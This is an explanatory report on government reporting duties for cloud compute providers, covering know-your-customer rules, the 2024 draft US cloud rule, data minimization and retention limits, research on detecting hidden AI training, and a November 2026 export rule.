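# Data Minimization and Retention Limits in Cloud Compute Reporting to Governments

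## What is cloud compute reporting, and what do providers know about their customers?

Cloud compute reporting means that companies renting out computing power, called compute providers, tell a government who their customers are and, under some proposals, when a customer trains a very large AI model. Governments have long relied on other private companies in similar ways. Airlines check and record passengers' identities, banks check who their customers are, and in some countries telephone and internet companies must keep records of their users' activity for a fixed time. For computing power, lawmakers have yet to settle which facts about customers providers should report, how long anyone should keep them, and who may see them.

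Most of this renting is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs software that it chooses. Customers range from a student who needs one machine for an afternoon to an AI developer who needs far more. A training run, the computation in which an AI model learns from data, can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips (AI accelerators, mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) on a fast shared network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent because building a data center for such work costs so much up front. Some of the largest developers run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply there, since a firm could otherwise escape them by not treating its AI division as a customer.

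FLOP measures the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. A reporting threshold is the amount of compute above which a provider must report. The best-known threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's then-leading H100 chips for 90 days to reach it.

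### Why governments want the reports

One motive is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent the chips over the internet, and that no formal mechanism existed to detect this. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies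 with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To apply this test, a data center operator must know where its customer and the customer's ultimate parent are headquartered.

Investigators of cyberattacks, by contrast, need to trace a server's address to the person who rented it, since attackers also rent servers. The rental may be tiny, so a rule with this purpose has to cover a great many ordinary customers. The 2024 draft United States rule would require providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Heim and colleagues note that critics doubt such blanket checks would do much against cyber threats, and object that they would reduce privacy and make American providers less competitive.

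The third motive is to detect very large training runs. Egan and Heim argue that a government told about such runs would know which firms work at the frontier, could approach them about risks early, and could check whether they keep their safety commitments. Such a rule would cover only a handful of customers. The government would need their identities and the size of each run, but not the records of a student using one machine.

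All three motives lead to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish and check a customer's identity before or while serving them. The model comes from banking. American banks must run a customer identification program, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts after they open, and report suspicious activity. They must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer company, because a shell company can conceal that person. When banks had to report cash dealings above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim warn that a developer could likewise split a training run across accounts or providers. To catch this, a provider would have to compare records, perhaps with its competitors, which creates pressure to collect and share more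 customer data.

Three ideas from data-protection law push the other way, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains all of them:

- Data minimization means collecting and passing on only the data that a stated purpose needs.
- Purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose for which someone collected it, or for a compatible one.
- A retention limit is a maximum time after which the holder must delete data or strip it of identity. It differs from a retention floor, the minimum time for which the holder must keep it, and a single record can be subject to both.

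Which customer data a government needs depends on its purpose. An export-control officer needs to know the customer's ultimate parent company. Someone investigating an intrusion needs to know who controlled a particular IP address at a particular minute, possibly months ago. Neither has an obvious use for the other's data, so a single reporting form that serves both will contain more than either needs.

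### Collecting, sending and keeping

Debates about reporting often treat three decisions as one: what the provider collects, what it sends to the authorities, and what the government keeps. Heim and colleagues separate the first two, defining record keeping as collecting and organizing information about customers and their use of the hardware, and reporting as handing over information that the law requires. They suggest that regulators might get high-level usage data on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless they are needed for an enforcement case or by a court. For general policy questions, such as how computing power spreads across an economy, they think aggregated and anonymized statistics would be enough.

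The third decision should also be made separately for the provider and the government, because each holds a copy of the data after a report. Suppose a rule requires providers to delete identity documents two years after an account closes. If a provider has already sent scans to a ministry, the rule doesn't require the ministry to delete them. Each copy needs its own time limit and list of people with access.

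A rule that can look modest because it requires no routine reports still widens the state's reach over customers if it sets a long minimum retention period. An official with the right legal order may later obtain any records the provider had to keep, including those of customers whom nobody has reported for anything.

### Layers of information

Providers can report only the information they have. Heim and colleagues reviewed the published privacy policies of large and small cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

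| Layer | Examples | Did providers already collect it? | Reliability and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access, device identifiers | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible for customers to alter |
| Operating measurements of a whole cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Customers can reshape their work to mislead, probably at a cost in speed |
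| Operating measurements of a single machine | How busy the chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | As above; the readings may also expose details of the customer's data |
| Workload content | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers cannot normally keep or inspect it, by design |

The identity layer contains the most private detail. Besides names and bank accounts, it can include government identity documents, tax numbers, login locations and time zones, device languages, and web cookies that reveal sites customers have visited. Providers already share some of this data with outside companies for fraud prevention and marketing, and with governments that make an enforceable request. But in 2023, Egan and Heim found no obligation for American cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced chips. A KYC rule for the cloud would therefore mainly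 improve the quality of identity data that providers already collect.

Billing data, by contrast, contains little detail but is trustworthy, because the provider itself assigns the machines and meters the hours. Even a customer that gives a false name can hardly use 10,000 chips while the invoice lists 100.

Providers collect operating measurements to find faults, balance loads and keep machines working properly. The measurements can also serve as evidence about customers, though they were not designed for that.

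Workload content, in the last row, means a customer's code, data and model, as opposed to facts about how much computing the customer used. In an ordinary rental, it is protected largely by contract and the provider's internal discipline, although "by design" suggests a technical barrier. Heim and colleagues also report that providers will not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. The barrier becomes technical only with confidential computing, in which the chip itself shields code and data from the machine's owner. In ordinary clouds, legislators could therefore remove the protection of workload content by statute.

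### Knowing the customer without reading the code

Egan and Heim claim that a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for large AI customers need not involve reading their code or training data, because providers can get the information they need from the order itself. Providers charge for chips by the hour, so they can use chip-hours to calculate the total FLOP available to a customer and begin identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold. To judge what the rental is for, they can look at the type of cluster ordered and how its GPUs are connected, which tend to differ between uses.

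The claim is largely sound as stated. A provider can identify a customer from documents and work out an upper limit on the size of a run from the invoice, without looking at the customer's files. Purpose is the weak point, as Egan and Heim concede, because a customer's statement about planned use is hard to verify and running a finished model for millions of users (inference) can take as much hardware as training one.

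The approach also raises a privacy problem, because it can build a substantial file on the people who run a company even if it leaves the company's software untouched. The paper says at one point that no privacy trade-offs are required, since providers already hold usage data, but this is true of code and chip-hours, not of personal details. Its list of possible requirements includes the full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key personnel and every beneficial owner. The list also includes the affiliations of directors and senior managers with research institutions in countries of concern, the origin of IP addresses, continuing checks on usage patterns, and the exchange of information between providers. The paper confines the burden to a small number of very large customers, which limits the harm considerably, but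 a rule for all foreign customers would lose that protection.

### Telling training from other work

An order for 20,000 chips over three months could be for training a model or running a popular chatbot. A government that wants reports only of training needs a way to tell the two apart, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to do this without looking at customers' content.

The attempt is plausible because training and inference use the hardware differently. To answer a user, a model makes a forward pass, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates those numbers. Large training runs also synchronize thousands of chips. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of these sites' power problems, training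 power use measured over hours resembles a large, steady industrial load that lasts for days or months, while inference power use varies randomly with demand.

The method most nearly ready for providers to use relies on counters built into the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Across 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. In each of five further rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. In the hardest case, the evader knew the inner workings of the previous classifier, and the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises the new classifier had not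 been trained on.

Even 98.2% accuracy may still be too low for reporting customers to a regulator. Two years earlier, Heim and colleagues had warned that the 5% error rate of earlier classifiers might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a false report. A 3% false alarm rate is lower, but a provider that applied the test once to each of 1,000 customers who were not training would still wrongly flag about 30. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training. The researchers also ran all the jobs themselves, on machines with at most eight GPUs, and Heim and colleagues had doubted whether results from such controlled datasets would carry over to real clouds.

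Providers can also learn about workloads from network traffic, and the evidence here comes from a much larger system. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, used records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much. From one minute of these records on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the team identified 19 separate training jobs, which the internal customers who owned them confirmed. The cluster was used for training, so the experiment does not test whether traffic can distinguish training from inference. It does show that a provider can use traffic records to group thousands of chips into individual jobs. A provider would need to do this to apply a rule about the size of a single run.

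Other researchers assume the data center's operator cannot be trusted, so they measure from outside its systems. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They also tested four ways to disguise training. Three failed almost completely against a classifier trained on the other disguises. The fourth, which updates only a small part of the model and mixes those updates with ordinary inference, cut detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule for the brief dip in power during each update brought detection back to at least 98%. All four disguises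 slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a detector that learns the pattern of current a GPU draws during an operator's declared work and flags anything that differs, so it doesn't need to learn what forbidden training looks like. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training, with a single false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on clean reference recordings of the declared work. If an operator slips training into them, the detector can fail without any outward sign. In one test, including 18 five-second windows (90 seconds) of training was enough to hide one kind of disguised run entirely.

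Both probe experiments concern one chip, and anyone monitoring 60,000 chips is unlikely to attach probes to them all. A meter on the building's power supply would be far simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a pattern typical of large training runs, in which power rises during computation and falls while the chips exchange results, roughly once a second. Using a meter that takes only two readings a second, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still caught 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result. However, the power data were simulated, and other loads with a regular rhythm, including some ordinary inference,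 can also trigger the alarm.

These detectors also fall short for reporting because they identify whether training is going on, while a reporting rule depends on whether a run has passed a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter would also pick up permitted smaller runs and could not by itself establish how large each one was. A provider would have to match the classifications to each customer's billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference could become harder to separate as developers put more computing into inference and adapt models after training. I think it would be too generous to expect 97% or 98% performance in a commercial cloud.

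### Personal data and trade secrets

One legal protection for these records is European data protection law, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A corporation's name, registered office and chip-hours usually fall outside this definition, but it covers information about the people connected to the corporation, such as a beneficial owner's home address, a director's passport scan or the IP address from which a named engineer logs in. Whether a billing entry is personal data can also depend on the customer, since 400 GPU-hours on a corporation's invoice relate to no particular person, while the same entry on a freelance researcher's invoice records that researcher's activity.

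American and European law both broadly define a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Billing data can qualify, since a rival who knew how many chips a developer had reserved, and from what date, might be able to predict when its next model would arrive. Information loses this protection once it is published, as happened when Meta disclosed that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days.

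Operating measurements can reveal much more about customers as they become more detailed. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as preserving privacy because they reveal nothing about code or data, which seems fair for nine coarse readings a second. Customers of training platforms commonly conceal how many machines a job uses and how they divide a model among them, but Jiang and colleagues recovered these details from network records, with complete accuracy on the five jobs they checked. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which attackers used physical signals to reconstruct a model's structure and internal numbers. They also cite work that recovered users' text from traces of how a model routed it internally, so a single detailed recording could contain both a company's trade secrets and other people's private messages.

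Gargiulo and Kulp sampled electrical current ten million times a second and found that their classifier worked nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256. An inspector who only needs to know whether a chip is training can therefore minimize data by recording far less than the instrument allows, or by keeping the result and deleting the recording.

Workload content can also fall under both protections. A model's code and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and its training data may include personal details of people who have never dealt with the provider.

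Pseudonymization replaces names with codes that only someone holding separate information can trace back. It gives some protection to an engineer whose login appears in a report, but little to the engineer's employer. So few customers rent computing power on the scale of a frontier training run that the size and date of the order may be enough to identify the company.

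## What would the draft United States cloud rule have providers collect and report?

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect many of these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require the companies to identify their foreign customers and keep files on them. Most of these files would stay with the companies. The companies would also have to report to the Department whenever a foreign customer trained a very large AI model. These training reports would affect far fewer people than the identity checks but would give the government far more information about each customer.

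The published document contains the proposed regulation and a preamble in which the Department explains the regulation and asks the public for advice. The two don't always match, and where they differ, providers would have to follow the regulation.

### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep secure records about them, and limit outsiders' access to those records. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the training reports. It also extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers, which are non-US firms that buy cloud capacity from a US provider and resell it.

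Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to *Two Weeks In*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's review of the new administration's early technology policy. Trump's own order, Executive Order 13984, appears to remain in force. It rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, and in June 2025 he amended the order that declared it. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) mentions amendments to the 2015 order and to the later Executive Order 14144, but not to 13984.

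The identity checks are therefore still authorized by a presidential order, but the training reports no longer are. Commerce would probably need a new order to revive the reports, because the draft relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives its powers to the President.

The Department took comments until April 29, 2024, and appears to have published neither a final rule nor a withdrawal since. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the draft as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, amends different regulations and doesn't finalize the draft.

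### The customer file

Section 7.302 would require every American IaaS provider to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP), a procedure for establishing who its customers are. American resellers would need one too, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as providers. The definition of IaaS includes free trials. The Department also reads it to include content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and domain name resolution (which converts a web address into a machine's numerical address). These three services are of little use for training a large model, so including them makes sense only for investigating cyberattacks.

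Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain the following about the customer and each foreign beneficial owner:

- Full legal name or, for a business, every name it has traded under.
- Street address and the places from which the customer will use the service. A company would also give the jurisdiction in which it is organized and the names of its beneficial owners.
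- Means and source of payment, such as a credit card number, account number, transaction identifier or cryptocurrency wallet address.
- Email address and telephone number.
- IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access or administrative action.

The draft rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Because this definition identifies people rather than parent companies, an export-control officer might not be able to learn from the file where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

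The access records can't exist before the account opens, so this item makes sense only as a running log. For an engineer who logs in every day, the log would show working hours and travel. The draft rule links the log to "ongoing verification" of who controls the account, which might limit the duty to logins the provider uses for that check, though a cautious provider would probably keep records of them all.

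The list also leaves out the first record a cyberattack investigator would need, which shows who was renting the attacking server. The draft rule covers the IP addresses from which customers connect to their accounts, but doesn't expressly cover those the provider assigned to their servers. Providers can presumably look these up, but the list doesn't require them to keep a record.

The Department left out national identification numbers, which Egan and Heim had included among the possible requirements of their own scheme. Public comments had persuaded it that verifying the numbers would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to establish identity. Providers may still end up storing the numbers, however. They may verify identity through documents, other methods or both, and a provider that relies on a document must keep "a copy or description" of it. Keeping a copy of a passport means keeping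 its number, which a description such as "French passport, checked on May 3, matches name" would leave out.

Most of this information would not go to the government routinely. Under section 7.304, providers would send the Department an annual certification. It would mainly describe the provider: how it verifies identity, which tools it uses to detect malicious activity and large training runs, how many customers it has, and who its foreign resellers are. For each foreign customer whose identity it has not verified, the provider would also give the date the account began, its plan for completing the check, and any other information it has "on the nature of the account". The provider would keep the rest on file until an investigator requested it, since one stated purpose of the regulation is to "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records".

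Foreign resellers would have to run their own identification programs. An American provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to cut off that reseller within 30 days. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, objected that resellers guard their customer lists closely and would suffer commercially if they had to share them with suppliers. The draft rule's identity checks give little basis for this fear, because resellers would mostly pass on procedures and statistics rather than customer files.

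### Sorting foreign customers from Americans

Although the identity checks target foreigners, a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The draft regulation would require procedures for obtaining identifying information from "each potential customer" and beneficial owner, and reasonable due diligence on anyone who claims to be American. The Department goes further in the preamble, where it says providers would collect the minimum data listed above from all prospective customers, though they would not have to verify Americans' identities.

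The definition of a "U.S. person" makes the sorting harder. It includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States, so a Canadian student in Boston would count as a U.S. person. The rule would still cover a company registered in Delaware if a co-founder in Berlin owned 30 percent of it, because one foreign beneficial owner is enough.

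The Coalition argued that a provider would have to verify every customer's identity to be confident about which ones were not foreign. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, raised the same objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), noting that a foreign customer could otherwise escape the checks by claiming to be American. The Department answers that the procedures need only be "risk-based", so a provider could ask less of customers of low-risk services.

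This answer would be more convincing if the draft included a safe harbor, a set of steps that regulators promise to accept as sufficient. Without one, providers would have to guess how much checking was enough. The draft has no penalty for collecting too much, but the civil penalty for checking too little could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could mean up to 20 years in prison.

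Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its owners were U.S. persons, the rest of the regulation would no longer apply to the account. The provider would not have to keep the records for the minimum period or delete the data it had collected to verify their status, and the regulation's limits on who may see the records would not apply. The Department evidently saw the problem, because it asked in the preamble whether secure deletion standards exist and whether it should require them for accounts that only U.S. persons open, own and can access, but it did not propose such a requirement.

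### The training report

Section 7.308 would require a provider to report any "covered transaction" it knows of. A covered transaction is one by or for a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model whose capabilities could be used in cyberattacks. Knowledge would include being aware of a high probability that a transaction is covered, and the Department could infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. In one of the Department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, a training run that was at first too small to report becomes reportable when the plans change.

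The draft sets no minimum model size for reporting. The Department planned to publish the technical conditions later in "interpretive rules" and said they might include an amount of compute. The Coalition objected that almost any model could help an attacker in some way, even by generating telephone numbers to dial, so providers would have to report every foreign customer's AI work. It also argued that the conditions would create new legal obligations, which agencies must normally open to public comment, whatever the Department called them. Both criticisms seem fair. The Department invited comment on the reporting duty without giving the number that would determine how many customers it covered, and it described the future conditions as "binding", which supports the Coalition's legal point.

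A provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to file with the Department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. A reseller that first learned of a transaction on day 25 would have until day 40 to report it, ten days after its provider's deadline.

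The Coalition's worry about customer lists is more justified here than for the identity checks, because the reseller would have to give its supplier the customer's name, payment details and training plans, and some suppliers develop AI models themselves.

The preamble describes a shorter report than the one the regulation would require:

| Information about the customer or the run | Preamble | Regulation |
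|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate beneficial owner | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Date and time of each access to the account | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Existence of the training run | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated number of operations | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Expected start and completion dates | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training practices, including the type of chip | Not mentioned | Yes |
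| Policies for protecting the trained model's weights | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Serious security incidents in the past four years | Not mentioned | Yes |

In the preamble, the Department lists less information than the regulation would require, then asks what additional information, "if any", it should require. Anyone who read only the preamble would have commented on a much less intrusive report. The regulation's wording also looks unfinished. It refers to "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which presumably means the model of accelerator.

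A provider could work out the number of operations, the dates and the type of chip from the customer's order, at least roughly. It would have to ask the customer about training practices and security. The incident history covers thefts of model weights or source code and "other damages of major concern", and isn't limited to the provider's own cloud. The government has reason to want this information, since a stolen model is dangerous whoever trained it. But a developer would have to tell its provider about past break-ins at the company, and the provider would then have to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete" without being able to check it.

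The list of fields is also only a minimum. After any report, the Bureau of Industry and Security could request further information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to supply all responsive information. The clause that allows these requests doesn't limit them to the reported run or to information the provider already holds, and it doesn't require the bureau to give reasons or get a senior official's approval. Nothing in the draft would stop the bureau from demanding workload content, such as a customer's code or training data, although other laws might.

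Industry's main objection to the training report was that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads, as the Coalition wrote. ITIF added that legitimate uses are none of a provider's business. But the duty to report depends on what a provider knows, and a company that rents out tens of thousands of chips for months will usually have some idea of what they are for. The technical claim has also weakened since 2024, as researchers have learned to recognize training from chip counters and power use, though mostly outside commercial clouds. Although the duty depends on knowledge, the annual certification must describe the provider's tools for detecting large training runs, so a provider with none might reasonably conclude that the Department expects it to start monitoring.

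The Coalition proposed letting providers rely on a customer's own certification that its model falls outside the rule. This would keep code and data private, but a developer could lie. The provider could at least compare the certification with the customer's bill. ITIF warned that developers could also stay just below any threshold, and a bill for a single account wouldn't show a training run split among several providers.

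### Retention and access

Providers would have to keep the customer file for "at least two years" after the account is closed or last used. In the preamble, the Department describes "a period of two years", which it considers necessary for law enforcement to get the records if it later suspects an account of hosting malicious activity. The rule would set a minimum but no maximum, so a provider could keep every file forever and still comply.

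Providers would have to keep some records on long-standing customers for much longer than two years. The two-year period starts only when the account falls out of use or closes, and the required record includes all the identifying information obtained under the program, apparently including the login log. If a customer opened an account in 2025 and used it until closing it in 2035, the provider would have to keep the record of a login from the first week until 2037. The clause also doesn't settle whether the period runs from last use or from closure. If a customer stopped using an account in 2025 but didn't close it until 2028, the duty could end in 2027 or in 2030.

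The Department asked whether some other arrangement could give investigators both immediate and long-term access. Deleting old logins while keeping the customer's current identity details would be one possibility, but the draft doesn't distinguish between kinds of data. (How other fields set such periods is a matter for the section on retention.)

The draft rule's access clause is weaker than the order it is based on. According to the Department's summary, Executive Order 13984 calls for limits on all third-party access unless it is consistent with the order *and* allowed by law. The draft rule permits access that is "consistent with this subpart *or* lawful", so a provider could share the files with anyone unless some other law forbade it.

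People outside law enforcement may want these records. The Coalition noted that the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, had argued for a definition of IaaS broad enough to include web hosting and domain registration. A studio with a valid subpoena in a piracy case would have lawful access to the records, although piracy has little to do with the national emergency behind the rule. The clause is stronger on security. It would require providers to use methods, such as encryption, to keep out unauthorized outsiders and any employee without a need to know.

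Both clauses bind only providers. None of the regulation's eleven sections limits how long the Department may keep a training report, which officials may read it, whether they may pass it to other agencies, or what else they may use it for. Any such limit would have to come from other rules, such as the general provisions of the regulations the draft would be added to, or federal law on records and privacy.

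The gap matters because the Department could use what it learned to restrict customers. Under section 7.307, the Secretary could ban or set conditions on accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a foreign jurisdiction, if that person or jurisdiction was linked to cyberattacks. Each measure could last up to 365 days and be renewed. The Secretary would first consult the heads of six other departments and agencies, including the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The draft does not specify which customer data they might receive or whether they would have to delete it afterward.

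### The exemption for providers that fight abuse

Under section 7.306, a provider could avoid the identification program by persuading the Secretary that it had good defenses against abuse. It would set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to identify warning signs of malicious activity, watch for them and respond. It would still have to file training reports.

One factor in the exemption decision would be whether the provider belonged to a consortium developing "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". The draft defines this as using privacy-enhancing technologies to analyze data without linking it to individuals or devices more than the system needs, and with control over alteration, deletion and selective disclosure. For example, two providers might learn that the same stolen card had paid for accounts with both of them, without showing each other their customer lists.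 The consortium would provide tools and expertise for smaller companies, and members could try methods in a test environment before using them. The draft addresses data minimization most seriously in this optional exemption rather than in the duties that would apply to everyone else.

The Coalition doubted that the exemption would much reduce what customers have to disclose. One of the warning signs on the Department's list is suspicious personal information or identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it has collected some. The regulation lists this sign only as an example, so a provider could argue for a program based on unusual account activity instead. Its customers would then hand over fewer documents but have their account use monitored more closely, which some might not prefer.

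The Coalition and ITIF also objected that the exemption was too uncertain to justify the investment, because the Secretary could revoke it at any time. In deciding whether to grant it, the Secretary would also consider whether a provider voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement, including by supplying forensic information. A provider could improve its chances of exemption by giving investigators more data than the law required, though any disclosure would still have to be lawful.

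### Would the identity checks be worth it?

When the Department first asked for views on the identity checks in 2021, it received 21 comments. Many favored keeping records across a wide range of cloud services, while others doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers.

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee later supported the doubters. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comment, the committee concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse, and that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. ITIF cited as an example Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

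The Department argued that attackers rent a server, use it and move on before investigators can trace them, and that legal orders fail when a reseller never recorded who the customer was. It admitted that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. Records can still be useful when customers give false identities, which is the problem critics raised. A cryptocurrency wallet that paid for two accounts under different false names connects them, and a shared login address may too. This is a reason to keep payment and login records, but a much weaker reason to collect home addresses from honest customers.

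The two sides were also far apart on cost. The Department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It put the total cost at between roughly $271,000 and $172 million a year. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, and one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Bank reviews are probably a poor guide, since banks have wider duties to examine and monitor their customers. But 20 minutes seems optimistic for tracing a foreign company's owners through documents in another language.

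Verifying customers' identities could create privacy risks as well as costs. The Coalition expected providers to hire outside identity-verification companies, because their own systems were not built to check documents and compare them with live images of customers. Each of these companies could hold another copy of the data. ITIF warned that hackers might target providers to steal scanned identity documents. The draft reduces this risk by requiring secure storage. It also lets providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy, and a provider that did so would have no scans to steal.

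ITIF also objected that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars providers from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies. This objection applies mainly to the training reports, because the identity files would stay with providers until an investigator made a lawful request. ITIF further argued that the rule would cause conflict with the European Union over Europeans' data. The Department had answered earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law by saying that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It didn't name the exemptions, so a European regulator would have had little to assess.

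The Coalition also argued that law-abiding people have good reasons not to give out their names and addresses, and that people living under repressive governments rely on proxy services for their privacy. Because most of them are not U.S. persons, the checks would apply to them directly, and a provider that couldn't verify their identities might have to turn them away. The draft requires procedures for helping customers who fail verification, but these wouldn't help a dissident who is afraid to attempt it.

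A narrower rule could have avoided much of this. For example, a dissident's proxy account would fall far outside Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal, which covered only very large AI customers. The Department considered narrowing its rule differently, by excluding small providers, but decided against it because attackers could use even a small provider to reach critical infrastructure. That reasoning applies to the identity checks, since an attack may need only one cheap server, but not to the training reports, because no one can train a frontier model on a single cheap server.

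## Which reporting duties on compute providers are in force or pending?

As of early December 2026, no US rule in force appears to require cloud companies to report regularly to the government on their customers or their customers' training runs. The closest is the November 2026 export rule, which requires data centers abroad to find out who owns their customers and, in some cases, to get a license to serve them. The other US measures are pending rules and bills. Since 2022, India has required cloud companies to keep a file on every customer.

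| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Information it concerns | Limits on keeping or seeing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Customers' headquarters and owners, computing capacity supplied | Five-year minimum for companies' records; general export law governs who may see filings |
| Draft US cloud rule (January 2024) | Proposed, not finalized | Foreign customers' identities, large training runs | Two-year minimum; weak limits on access to providers' copies |
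| US proposal on large models and clusters (September 2024) | Apparently dormant | Developers' training plans, owners' clusters | Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026, not law | None directly | None of its own |
| House draft on cloud customer checks (January 2026) | Draft | Foreign customers' identities | None |
| India's CERT-In directions | In force since 2022 | All customers' identities, owners, IP addresses and purposes | Minimum periods of five years for customer files and 180 days for logs |

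### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the export rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public has until January 19, 2027 to comment. Under an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", so its "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

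A seller needs a license to ship such chips to a data center if the seller knows the center will supply a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list. BIS will decide on license applications case by case.

The license requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If an operator in Malaysia at first serves only local firms, then rents most of its machines to a Chinese company, that change of use also requires a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this is true even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original purchase, and even if the chips have been put into a foreign-made server.

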